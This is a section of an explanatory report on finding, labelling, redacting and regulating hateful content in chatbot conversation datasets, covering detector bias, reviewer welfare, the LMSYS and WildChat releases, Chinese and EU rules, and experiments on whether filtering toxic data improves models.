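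Sabadin and colleagues argue that both kinds of error occur because detectors judge the form of a message instead of what it does. They tested five open systems in eleven languages on hateful sentences and harmless ones that looked similar. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system told the two kinds of sentence apart less well than an individual native speaker did. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, a company that sells safety technology, and the study didn't test their proposed remedy, a detector that recognises behaviour. The results still support having native speakers review flagged turns, even when a recent model did the flagging.

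A dataset maker can also check a detector for gaps between groups before using it. One measure is the difference in AUC:

ΔAUC = AUC(group A) − AUC(group B)

Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, estimate the gap between groups with fewer queries. They train two stand-in models that both reproduce the scores the detector has given so far, one with the largest possible gap and one with the smallest. They then send the detector the comments on which the stand-ins disagree most, and repeat the process until the two gaps are close. In one test this took 144 queries on average, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling balanced across groups. The detector in that test had a large gap (0.14) because the researchers had deliberately trained it to be biased. The method does not reduce the number of human labels needed, and if those labels contain a dialect bias, a detector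 with the same bias will look fair.

### Majority votes and individual labels

Most datasets keep one label per item, usually the one that the majority chose. This works well when reviewers make occasional, unrelated mistakes. If each reviewer recognises 90% of hateful turns, a majority of three will recognise

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97%.

It works badly when most reviewers make the same mistake. Suppose 20% of reviewers speak African American English, and only they understand that a certain turn is harmless. A single random reviewer will label it correctly 20% of the time. A majority of three will do so only

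0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 10%

of the time, and a majority of five only 6%. Paying for more labels makes the result worse, and it also looks more reliable because a larger panel stands behind it. The same thing happens when only a minority of reviewers recognise a coded insult.

If a dataset keeps every reviewer's label, including those in the minority, developers can later choose a rule that suits their purpose. For example, they can delete turns that all three reviewers called hateful and read the turns on which they disagreed. They can also train a classifier on the share of reviewers who chose "hateful" instead of on a yes-or-no label. If the dataset also records who gave each label, researchers can check whether speakers of a dialect label text in that dialect differently from other reviewers.

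Recording individual labels and reviewers' backgrounds has drawbacks. The labels include careless mistakes as well as insights, and nobody can tell which is which from one label. Information about reviewers' race or beliefs is sensitive and could identify them in a small team. A filter must also keep or remove each turn, so someone still needs a rule for turning the labels into a decision.

On balance, a dataset maker should store every reviewer's label under a pseudonym, and publish the majority label alongside them for people who want only one. Speakers of a dialect should decide the labels for turns in that dialect. Finding those turns automatically is unreliable, as the C4 texts showed, so any reviewer should be able to decline to label a turn they aren't sure they understand.

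### What the work does to reviewers

In the best-documented case, which Perrigo investigated, OpenAI began sending passages to the outsourcing company Sama in November 2021 to get labels for a toxicity detector. It sent tens of thousands in all. OpenAI confirmed that the work contributed to a tool built into ChatGPT and to efforts to remove toxic data from training sets. About three dozen workers in Kenya worked in three teams, one each for hate speech, violence and sexual abuse.

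OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama's workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, according to payslips and other documents. Sama put the range at $1.46 to $3.74 and said the $12.50 also covered costs such as buildings and managers.

All four workers who spoke to Perrigo said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse and called the work "torture". They were entitled to counselling but found it rare and unhelpful, partly because of pressure to work faster. Sama said workers could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups. Four people are too few to show how common such harm was among the three dozen workers, but the material they describe makes it easy to believe.

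The project also lacked a reliable way to settle hard cases. More senior workers checked the labels. One worker asked OpenAI how to label a story in which a character's consent became ambiguous, but the document that recorded the question contained no answer.

Sama ended the contracts eight months early. It said that OpenAI had asked for illegal images in a separate project, which OpenAI called a miscommunication. Workers said their managers had instead cited TIME's earlier report on Sama's Facebook moderators. Most of the workers moved to jobs without their monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. One worker said the workers had told the company that the work was a way to provide for their families. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop doing content moderation, cutting about 200 jobs in Nairobi. TIME's report on the Facebook moderators led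 to a lawsuit against Facebook in Kenya and a successful vote to form a union, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*.

Some of the measures that improve labels also increase the harm to reviewers. In the example of a million turns, collecting three labels per item means that reviewers read hateful turns 27,000 times. If one reviewer were enough for the most obvious half of the hateful turns, that number would fall to 18,000. Removing exact copies first would reduce it further without making the labels worse.

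Reviewers from the groups under attack are often the best at recognising a disguised insult or a harmless use of dialect, but the work is harder to make safe for them because they would spend their days reading hatred aimed at their own group. A dataset maker who needs their judgement should pay them well, limit their hours and let them refuse any item without losing money.

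## Redacting, labelling, restricting or withholding a dataset

Once reviewers have settled which turns are hateful or discriminatory, the dataset's makers have to decide what to do with them. They have six main options, which they can combine:

| Option | What it preserves | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mask a word | The rest of the turn | Readers can often still see the prejudice |
| Delete the turn | The rest of the conversation | The replies around it stop making sense |
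| Delete the conversation | All other conversations | Harmless turns disappear too, including objections to the prejudice |
| Keep the text with a warning label | Everything | Developers may ignore the label |
| Gate access | Everything, for approved applicants | Someone may leak the text, and outsiders can't check research based on it |
| Withhold the dataset | Nothing for outsiders | Harmless data is lost too |

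A wrong flag does much more damage when it leads to deletion than when it only adds a label, because anyone reading the turn can ignore a wrong label, but people who have only the published dataset can't see that something is missing. When hate is rare, many flags are wrong, so dataset makers who delete automatically need a far more precise detector than those who only label.

### The options applied to one conversation

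Suppose two managers are chatting. Ana asks who should go to the Berlin trade fair, and Ben suggests Marta, who knows the customers best. In the third turn, the only discriminatory one, Ana objects, "She's just had a baby. Mothers can't keep their minds on work." Ben answers, "That's nonsense, and she asked to go." Ana gives in, saying, "Fair enough, I'll book her flight."

| Treatment | Turns left | Result |
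|---|---|---|
| Mask "mothers" | 5 | Ana still thinks a baby makes Marta unfit for the trip |
| Replace the third turn with "[removed]" | 5 | Ben objects to something the reader can't see |
| Delete the third turn | 4 | Ben seems to call his own suggestion nonsense |
| Delete the third and fourth turns | 3 | The conversation reads naturally, but Ben's objection is gone |
| Cut everything from the third turn on | 2 | The conversation reads naturally but stops early |
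| Delete the conversation | 0 | Four harmless turns are lost |
| Label the third turn | 5 | Nothing changes in the text |

Masking fails here because the prejudice isn't in any single word. It works much better for slurs. For example, the employee's complaint that a manager used a racial slur is just as clear with the slur masked.

Deleting only the third turn does the most damage to the rest of the conversation. Ben now speaks twice in a row, which many training formats don't allow, so the software may join his two turns into one that contradicts itself. Ana says "Fair enough" to an argument that is no longer there. A detector that checks the conversation again might also flag Ben for being rude to a colleague, although he was defending one.

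Deleting the third and fourth turns together avoids this, but only because Ana's last turn happens to fit Ben's first suggestion. Cutting the conversation off before the discriminatory turn is more reliable, because each remaining turn keeps all the turns that came before it. The earlier the prejudice appears, the more of the conversation this removes, up to nearly all of it.

A placeholder keeps the turns in order, but a model trained to predict every token will also learn to write "[removed]". Developers can prevent this by setting mₜ to 0 for the placeholder's tokens, which leaves them out of the loss. If they label Ana's remark instead, they can leave its tokens out in the same way, so that the model reads the remark as context for Ben's answer but doesn't learn to produce it. The label has to be on the turn, because a label on the whole conversation doesn't identify which of the five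 turns to leave out.

### LMSYS-Chat-1M: everything published, with labels

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a dataset of one million conversations with 25 chatbots, with moderation labels. They tried to remove conversations containing personal information but left unsafe ones intact for safety research. The labels are the output of OpenAI's moderation classifier, which they ran on every message.

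They counted a conversation as flagged if the classifier flagged any message in it. That gave 54,427 conversations, or 5.4%. A conversation can belong to several categories:

| Category | Flagged conversations | Share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 33,968 | 62% |
| Harassment | 21,167 | 39% |
| Violence | 9,499 | 17% |
| Hate | 3,591 | 7% |
| Self-harm | 863 | 2% |

Deleting every flagged conversation to get rid of hate would have removed about 15 conversations for each one the classifier flagged as hateful. Because the researchers published the categories, a developer can remove only the 3,591 conversations flagged as hateful and keep the rest.

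A conversation with no label may still be harmful. Zheng and colleagues found many potentially harmful conversations that OpenAI's classifier had passed, and built a small test from about a hundred messages, most of which were toxic messages it had missed. The next version of the classifier got an F1 score of only 36% on this test, compared with 71% for GPT-4. The test was unfair to OpenAI's classifier by design, since it consisted largely of an earlier version's mistakes. But those mistakes are also in the published labels, which came from a 2023 classifier with no category for stereotypes, so Ana's remark about mothers might well have no label.

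Keeping the flagged conversations made two projects possible. In the first, the researchers trained a better detector. They took the top 1,000 flagged messages in each of the five categories, added 1,000 ordinary ones and had GPT-4 explain each decision. They then fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, a small open model, on these explanations and 3,000 conversations from another dataset. Its F1 on the difficult test rose from 35% to 65%. The second project was a study by Zeng, Hasan and He of how users mistreat chatbots, which relied on the same corpus and its labels.

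The drawback of labelling is that everyone who gets the corpus also gets the hateful text, and developers can train on it without using the labels.

### WildChat-4.8M: an open version and a restricted one

A larger WildChat collection came out in 2025 in two versions. *WildChat-4.8M* (2025) is open and has 3,199,860 conversations. *WildChat-4.8M-Full* (2025) has 4,743,336, including the toxic ones, and is gated. Applicants must explain in detail why they need toxic data, and vague reasons such as "for research purposes" are rejected. Both versions exclude 60,854 conversations that OpenAI's classifier flagged for sexual content involving minors.

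The restricted part is

4,743,336 − 3,199,860 = 1,543,476 conversations,

or 32.5% of the full version. That is six times the share that Zheng and colleagues flagged. The users were different, but WildChat's rule also catches more. It marks a conversation as toxic if either of two classifiers, OpenAI's or Detoxify, flags any message from the user or the chatbot. In the first WildChat release, OpenAI's classifier alone flagged 6.05% of user turns, but at least one of the two flagged 10.46%.

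Long conversations are more likely to end up in the restricted version, just as long web pages were more likely to contain a word on the C4 blocklist. If each message independently has a 5% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag is 10% for two messages, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. The real increase is slower because toxic messages tend to occur together. Even so, a single swear word at the end of a long conversation about a tax return may put the whole conversation in the restricted version.

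Most of the restricted conversations probably contain no hate. In the first WildChat release, OpenAI's classifier found hate in 0.14% of the material and sexual content in 5.93%. The 2025 release has no comparable breakdown, but even if 1% of its conversations were hateful, that would be about 47,000, or 3% of the number its makers restricted.

The split also changes what the open version can show about how people use chatbots. The two dataset pages list the number of conversations with each model, which makes it possible to calculate how many the makers restricted:

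| Model | Full version | Open version | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2,524,680 | 1,539,780 | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 945,660 | 634,037 | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 268,167 | 202,915 | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 853,691 | 688,900 | 19% |
| o1-preview | 61,525 | 53,307 | 13% |
| o1-mini | 61,396 | 58,529 | 5% |

The pages don't explain these differences. People may have used the o1 models, which were built for reasoning, mostly for mathematics and code, and conversations with some models may have been longer. Anyone who compares the models using only the open version is missing two-fifths of the conversations with one model and almost none of those with another.

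The open version isn't free of prejudice either. Neither classifier is good at finding polite discrimination, so the open version would probably include Ana and Ben's conversation but might leave out two football fans swearing at a referee. The full version includes both classifiers' results for each message, so approved applicants can filter more carefully, for example by removing only the messages that OpenAI's classifier scored highly for hate. A second open version filtered only for hate would give the public more data, but its makers would have to accept publishing a lot of sexual text.

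### ShareTrawl: no release without a completed check

*sharetrawl* (2026) is a collection of 244,484 conversations that people made public through share links, mostly from ChatGPT and Grok. It includes toxic conversations because its maintainers think that removing them from public datasets has held back research on harm. The maintainers approve each applicant by hand. Successful applicants promise not to identify anyone or pass the data on, and to apply their own filters before training a model on it.

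Before each weekly update to the collection, the maintainers run an automatic check for child-safety material. The check "fails closed", meaning a conversation stays out unless the check clears it. If the classifier refuses to answer, the conversation goes into quarantine. If the software crashes partway through, the conversation stays out until a later run clears it.

This rule covers only child-safety material, and hateful conversations go into the dataset with a label. Dataset makers who want to keep hate out could use the same rule. GPT-5-mini gave Becker and colleagues unusable answers for 124 texts, and the rule would have withheld all of them, 70 hateful and 54 harmless. The rule can't help when a detector confidently gives the wrong answer, which is the usual problem with implicit hate.

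Two language models produce ShareTrawl's harm labels. A cheap model reads each conversation and passes anything slightly suspicious to Claude Opus 4.8, which assigns a score from 0 to 100 and one or more categories. Of 243,997 conversations, 14,998 (6.15%) scored 50 or more. Hate was again a small part of these. Opus put 12,564 of them under misinformation and 2,424 under its main category for hate and harassment.

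The maintainers also checked what the cheap model misses. They gave Opus 2,000 conversations that the cheap model had rejected, and Opus flagged one. If the same rate holds for all 151,783 rejected conversations, the first stage missed about

151,783 × 1/2,000 ≈ 76,

and at most 429 by the upper end of the maintainers' 95% confidence interval. Few dataset makers publish such a check, and it cost only 2,000 extra readings. It shows that the cheap model rarely loses what Opus would have flagged, but not how often Opus itself is right. People haven't checked the labels.

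Anyone who appears in a conversation can ask the maintainers to remove it. The maintainers then leave it out of the next weekly update and erase the dataset's earlier versions, so that nobody can download it from an old copy. They can't delete copies that people have already downloaded, so applicants for access must promise to delete any conversation the maintainers tell them has been removed. One practical advantage of gated access over open publication is that the maintainers know whom to tell. Scatter Lab had no list of recipients to notify when it left private KakaoTalk messages on GitHub for more than a year.

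### Korean public corpora

South Korea's National Institute of Korean Language at first withheld whole corpora. The institute publishes text for AI development on a website whose name means "everyone's corpus", and by 2022 it offered about 2.2 billion words there. Yu Hui-jeong (2022), a researcher at the institute, describes what happened to part of it in *Can Artificial Intelligence Tell Bad Words Apart?*

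The institute collected messenger chats with the consent of everyone in them and removed details that could identify people. It left out extremely sexual conversations and ones in which people planned crimes. But it deliberately kept some of the swearing because it saw swearing as a natural part of how people talk and useful to linguists and developers.

After the scandal over Lee Luda in early 2021, people questioned whether some of these chats were suitable for training AI. The institute stopped distributing the messenger corpus, as well as its spoken and web corpora because they also contained private language. It consulted experts and surveyed ordinary users about expressions in the three corpora. It then withheld the documents found to contain inappropriate expressions and used them to build a test for detectors. It planned to use part of this material in a 2022 competition on classifying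 unethical sentences.

This order was sensible because withholding everything stopped any harm while the institute worked out what was wrong, and the material it removed became useful for a different purpose. But researchers lost access to all the harmless conversations in the meantime. The survey is a weak tool for finding prejudice, because readers disagree widely about stereotypes. Yu acknowledges that judgements vary with age, sex and region, and considers perfect cleaning practically impossible.

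The experts recommended different ethical standards for building a corpus and for using it. Yu makes a similar distinction. To understand people, a model needs text that reflects how they really talk, with as little cleaning as possible. It also needs separate data that teaches it to recognise bad language if it has to avoid offensive replies. Under this approach, the institute can't call a corpus safe or unsafe without knowing how a developer will use it.

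Scatter Lab went further and decided to discard Luda's database and model. That made sense because the data included private messages used without proper consent, and cleaning them would not have fixed the lack of consent. The institute had consent, so it had good reason to repair its corpora instead.

AI Hub, a government platform for training data, also checks datasets before release, but it is unclear whether the checks cover hateful content. Koo reported in *Ministry of Science and ICT Opens 110 Additional AI Training Data Types* that the government released 110 datasets in June 2021 after a quality check and a preliminary review. Park (2022) mentions checks of quality and usability for another 190 datasets a year later in *Government will add 190 types of AI learning data to AI Hub*. If such checks cover only things like the accuracy of transcripts, they could pass a dataset of conversations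 full of prejudice.

AI Hub's application form requires applicants to give their name, date of birth and employer, choose up to three datasets and state a purpose for each. This makes it possible to trace who has the data, which may discourage misuse. But applicants fill in the same form whether they want pictures of household waste or private conversations.

### China's limits on harmful training data

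The makers of these datasets chose their own rules, but developers of public chatbots in China have a national standard with numerical criteria. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025, and developed from TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024. The "T" means that the standard is recommended, not mandatory, but it carries more weight in practice because it supports the process by which companies register AI services with the authorities.

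The standard lists nine kinds of discrimination: by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health, plus an "other" category. It lists promoting ethnic hatred separately, under political and social harms. Sexual orientation isn't named, so it would have to come under "other". OpenAI's definition of hate doesn't name age, occupation or region.

A company has to check its data at several points:

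1. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or a public dataset, it examines a random sample. If more than 5% contains "illegal and unhealthy" content, it may not collect from that source.
2. After collecting the data, it takes another sample. If more than 5% is bad, it may not train on data from that source.
3. It filters all the remaining data before training, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual spot checks.
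4. To test the result, people read at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. Software checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% must pass.

The last step comes from an appendix that the standard describes as "for reference". The appendix also calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 100 for each kind of discrimination, which makes at least 900 in total for discrimination. A list of 900 such keywords will find slurs, but it would not catch Ana's remark.

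The manual test allows

4,000 × (1 − 0.96) = 160

bad items. A corpus of a million items that just meets the standard would contain about 40,000. The sample is big enough to measure the overall share well. If 3% of a corpus is bad, people should find about 120 bad items and it will almost always pass. If 5% is bad, they should find about 200 and it will almost always fail.

A single limit covers all kinds of harm, which is a weakness. Pornography, false information, copyright violations and discrimination count equally, as does content that harms China's "national image". In LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAI's classifier flagged hate in 0.36% of conversations, so a random sample of 4,000 would include about 14 flagged conversations. A company could therefore keep every conversation flagged as hateful and still pass if it removed enough other harmful content. A separate limit for discrimination would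 prevent this, though measuring something so rare would require a much larger sample.

The result also depends on what counts as an item, which the standard doesn't define. Zheng and colleagues used OpenAI's classifier to flag 5.4% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while the same classifier flagged 3.65% of user turns in the English part. OpenAI's categories don't match China's, since its classifier doesn't look for political offences. If they did match, a company counting conversations would have to reject the corpus as a source, but one counting turns could accept it.

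The software test has a different weakness. A company that cleans its data with a keyword list and then tests it with the same list will find almost nothing and score close to 100%. The test is more informative if the company uses a detector that it didn't use for cleaning. The manual test is therefore more important, and it isn't very expensive. At the speed OpenAI's Kenyan reviewers reported, one person could read 4,000 passages in 16 to 27 shifts.

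The rules are much stricter for the examples that people write or label to teach a model ordinary tasks. Someone has to check a sample of each batch, and if the sample contains illegal or unhealthy content, the company must discard the whole batch. The company may therefore have to discard many conversations because of one discriminatory reply. Separate rules apply to data for making a model's replies safer, which often has to include harmful prompts. A second person must approve every item, and the standard recommends storing this data separately.

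The standard aims to do much more than protect people from prejudice. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated the draft of a companion standard as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, and points out that "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. CSET also doubts that the authorities can strictly enforce the more demanding parts of the main standard, since Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

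### The EU's duty to look for bias

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Providers must then take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases, but the Act sets no maximum share of harmful data.

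This duty covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing, so an ordinary chatbot doesn't fall under it. It applies to companies that sell or operate AI. Makers who only publish a dataset have no such duty, although their customers may ask them for the information. The duty also hasn't started yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

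Bias in this sense is different from hateful content. Suppose a company trains a hiring chatbot on recorded job interviews in which every speaker is polite, but the managers hire almost no women with children. A toxicity detector would flag nothing, yet the company would have to deal with the pattern. Deleting hateful text can also create bias. Filtering C4 with a word list, for example, removed many harmless pages about gay people. Filtering dialogue data this way might help a company pass China's test but give it a problem under Article 10.

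To find such gaps, a company often needs to know the race, religion or sexual orientation of the people in its data, which EU privacy law normally forbids it to process. The Act originally made an exception for high-risk systems. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Digital Omnibus has extended this exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. The European Commission wanted to allow the processing whenever it was "necessary", but the legislators kept the tougher condition of strict necessity. For example, a developer could use the exception to check whether a filter removes a larger share of what Black people write, but would probably have to show that less sensitive information wouldn't do. Since Lewis Silkin describes the exception as covering providers and deployers, a university that only publishes a corpus may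 not be able to rely on it.

Under Article 53, companies that offer general-purpose models, including those behind the main chatbots, must publish a summary of the content they used for training, following an official template. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. They must state in the template whether they trained on their users' conversations, which could fill some of the gaps that King, Klyman and colleagues found in privacy policies.

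The template also asks for a general description of how the company avoided or removed illegal content, but it doesn't require the company to say how much it found or how well its detectors work. Much of the content discussed in this section wouldn't appear in the summary at all because it is legal, such as Ana telling Ben that mothers can't keep their minds on work.

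## Does removing hateful data make a better model?

The case for deleting hateful text from training data rests on four premises:

1. Models reproduce the text they train on.
2. Detectors find most of the hateful data.
3. Removing it costs little.
4. Later training can't do the job as well.

The argument for deletion depends on all four points. If detectors miss most of the hate, deleting what they flag achieves little. If later training works as well as deletion, developers can keep the data, including the harmless text that detectors flag.

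### Do models reproduce hateful data?

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues published RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 99,000 sentence beginnings from web pages. They found that models sometimes completed even harmless ones with toxic text. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) repeated the test on part of the set with GPT-2 Small, an early model with 117 million parameters. Perspective API rated 4.2% of the model's continuations as toxic.

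Chatbots trained on forum threads had the same problem. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) gave two chatbots pretrained on Reddit posts from 4chan's politics board and from four Reddit forums. Perspective rated about 8% of one chatbot's replies to the 4chan posts as toxic and 7% of the other's, compared with between 1% and 4% of replies to the Reddit posts.

Neither test varied the training data, so they can't show that toxic data was the cause. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) came closer by testing a Facebook chatbot before and after fine-tuning on politer conversations. A classifier flagged 19.3% of the chatbot's replies in Reddit threads before fine-tuning and 10.0% after. It flagged 16.5% of people's replies in such threads, so the chatbot started out about as toxic as its source. But when people tried to provoke the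 chatbot, fine-tuning made no real difference. Its replies were acceptable 57% of the time before and 55% after.

In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test on dialogue data. They mixed polite conversations between crowd workers with replies from DiaSafety that agreed with a toxic remark, expressed a biased opinion or ignored a user's distress. These replies made up 10% of the mixture. Meta's Llama 2 gave a toxic reply to 13.1% of toxic remarks after fine-tuning on the polite conversations alone, and to 59.6% after fine-tuning on the mixture. The true rates are probably higher, because the classifier that counted toxic replies had a recall of only 60%. The models gave almost no toxic replies to harmless remarks.

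Models may also learn stereotypes from toxic text. For *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained a small model on a 100-million-word corpus that includes speech to children, subtitles and Wikipedia. They then trained it again without the 3.4% of sentences that classifiers had labelled toxic or hateful. The new model was clearly less likely to prefer a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. Removing the same number of harmless sentences reduced the bias much less, so the improvement didn't come just from having less data.

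### Do detectors find enough of it?

The rough estimate for WildChat suggested that two detectors together miss about a fifth of toxic user turns, and a fixed cut like the one used for Apertus can leave even more behind. The mixture that Cheruvu and colleagues made shows how much the leftovers matter. They had Llama 2 judge whether it was safe to continue each conversation and removed the examples it considered unsafe. This detector had an F1 of 89% on such material. Yet after fine-tuning on what was left, the chatbot still gave toxic replies to 44.1% of toxic remarks. The filter had therefore undone only

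(59.6 − 44.1) ÷ (59.6 − 13.1) = 33%

of the damage. With OpenAI's moderation classifier as the filter, the figure was 14%, and with Perspective it was 17%.

Cheruvu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a chatbot became toxic when only 1% of its training examples were toxic. If 10% of a dataset is toxic, a detector with 90% recall misses a tenth of the toxic examples, so about 1% of the filtered data is still toxic. Most real corpora contain far less prejudice than this mixture, so the same filter may work better on them.

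Detectors may be unable to find some influences in the training data. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) found in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that one model's preferences can pass to another through text unrelated to those preferences, although they tested preferences for animals, not prejudice.

### What does removal cost?

Filtering can remove a lot of data. Xu and colleagues tried two ways of filtering the Reddit threads used to pretrain a chatbot. The first dropped every example in which a classifier flagged the reply or the turns before it, and kept 70% of the data. The second dropped everything by users who had more than 12% of their posts flagged, and kept only 30%. The chatbot trained on the larger set was also safer, because many toxic posts come from people who don't write them often.

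Removing training text usually makes a model slightly worse, whatever the text is about. Trhlik and colleagues found that removing toxic sentences slightly lowered a model's scores for grammar and general knowledge, but so did removing harmless sentences, by just as much. The average scores don't show which groups lose most, and filters often remove harmless speech by and about minorities.

A model may also need toxic examples to recognise toxicity. Xu and colleagues point out that chatbots often copy what the user has said, so one trained without such examples may repeat a user's abuse. A 2023 study by Longpre and colleagues found that filtering toxic web pages out of training data made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most fields.

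### The 4chan experiment

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that has learned more about toxicity is easier to make polite afterwards. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on the same amount of text from C4 plus enough 4chan posts to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the mixture. They trained each version twice.

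The versions with more 4chan data were generally more toxic if left untreated. The researchers then steered them by changing their internal calculations during writing:

1. They recorded the activations of each attention head, a part of the model that combines information from different words. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text.
2. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to separate toxic from harmless text. This gives a direction v, along which the activations change as text becomes more toxic.
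3. They chose 30 heads whose classifiers worked well.
4. As the model wrote, they shifted the activations h of those heads away from toxicity.

In simplified form, the last step is

h′ = h − αv,

where α sets the strength. The table compares the version without 4chan data ("clean") with the 10% version. The researchers had each model continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scored the results from 0 to 100. The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

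| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
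| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

With every treatment, the model trained with 10% 4chan data ended up less toxic than the clean model. Steering worked best on the 10% model. Above 10%, the steered models became more toxic again but remained less toxic than the steered clean model.

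These results count against two of the premises. In this experiment, preference training lowered the ToxiGen score more than removing the 4chan data did. Removal lowered it from 49.5 to 41.4, while keeping the data and applying preference training lowered it to 27.5. Removal also made the model harder to improve afterwards, though it reduced general knowledge only slightly. On a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing would get 25%, the clean model scored 31.2% and the 10% version 32.1%.

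Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Suppose the direction for toxicity almost coincides with the direction for religion. Steering the model away from toxicity would then also disturb what it writes about religion. The researchers measure this overlap as a concept's entanglement,

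Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where each v has length 1. It is 0 if the concept's direction is independent of all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. In a tiny model with four dimensions and 12 patterns to represent, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. They think 4chan posts do the same for toxicity.

The evidence for this is weaker in the larger models. In the model trained with 25% 4chan data, the classifiers for individual heads were on average only about one percentage point more accurate than in the clean model. But more heads had very accurate classifiers, and those heads matter most for steering. The explanation also doesn't account for why steering works less well when 4chan data exceeds 10%.

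Part of the advantage disappears when the models write equally well. Strong steering raised the 10% version's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which is like choosing each next token from about 25 equally likely options instead of 14. A fairer comparison is between the 10% version with medium steering and the clean one with strong steering, since their losses are almost the same. The 10% version is then much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Li and colleagues also used ToxiGen to measure how well the heads detect toxicity. If they took the steering directions from the same classifiers, ToxiGen was the easier test.

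The models were also very small and trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens, less than half a percent of what Olmo 3 used. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment at any size. Li and colleagues don't recommend 10% as a general rule and advise developers to find the right amount by testing. The smallest share they added was 5%, so the experiment doesn't show whether a developer should delete the 0.14% of a chat log that a classifier flags as hate. Although 4chan posts are a kind of conversation, the models only had to continue web-style prompts, so the results are evidence about web text more than dialogue.

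### Removing single tokens

Filtering worked much better when the target was medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to prevent models from learning medicine without harming their knowledge of related subjects such as biology. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, using a small classifier to decide which tokens were medical. In one version, they excluded those tokens from the loss but kept them in the input. In another, they excluded the tokens from the loss and replaced them in the input with a placeholder.

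Replacing tokens in this way made the largest model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Deleting whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with 1/30 of the computing power. The token-filtered models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions and lost little in other subjects.

The largest model's medical knowledge was also hard to restore. The researchers had to fine-tune the model on 13 times as much text as they needed for a model that had learned medicine and then gone through "unlearning", later training meant to erase knowledge. For medicine, then, later training was less effective than removing the data.

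Token filtering also made the model easier to control, the opposite of what the 4chan experiment suggests. After training to refuse medical questions, the filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford think the filtered model only had to detect unfamiliar words. That wouldn't work for toxic text, which consists mostly of words that also appear in harmless training text. Hiding tokens also wouldn't help with Ana's remark about mothers, where the prejudice isn't in any single word.

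They also found that a poor classifier could still filter well if they lowered its threshold and trained the model for long enough. A lower threshold deletes more text, and losing paragraphs about biology matters less than losing conversations in a minority's dialect.

Filtering also worked in a study of dialogue data, though the study didn't target hate. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used a model to predict which of 1,000 UltraChat conversations, all of which had passed content moderation, would teach other models unwanted behaviour. Removing the conversations the model picked reduced the harm from fine-tuning on all four models tested. Removing a random half gave the worst result on three of the four, so the benefit didn't come from having less data.

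### Can later methods remove the hate?

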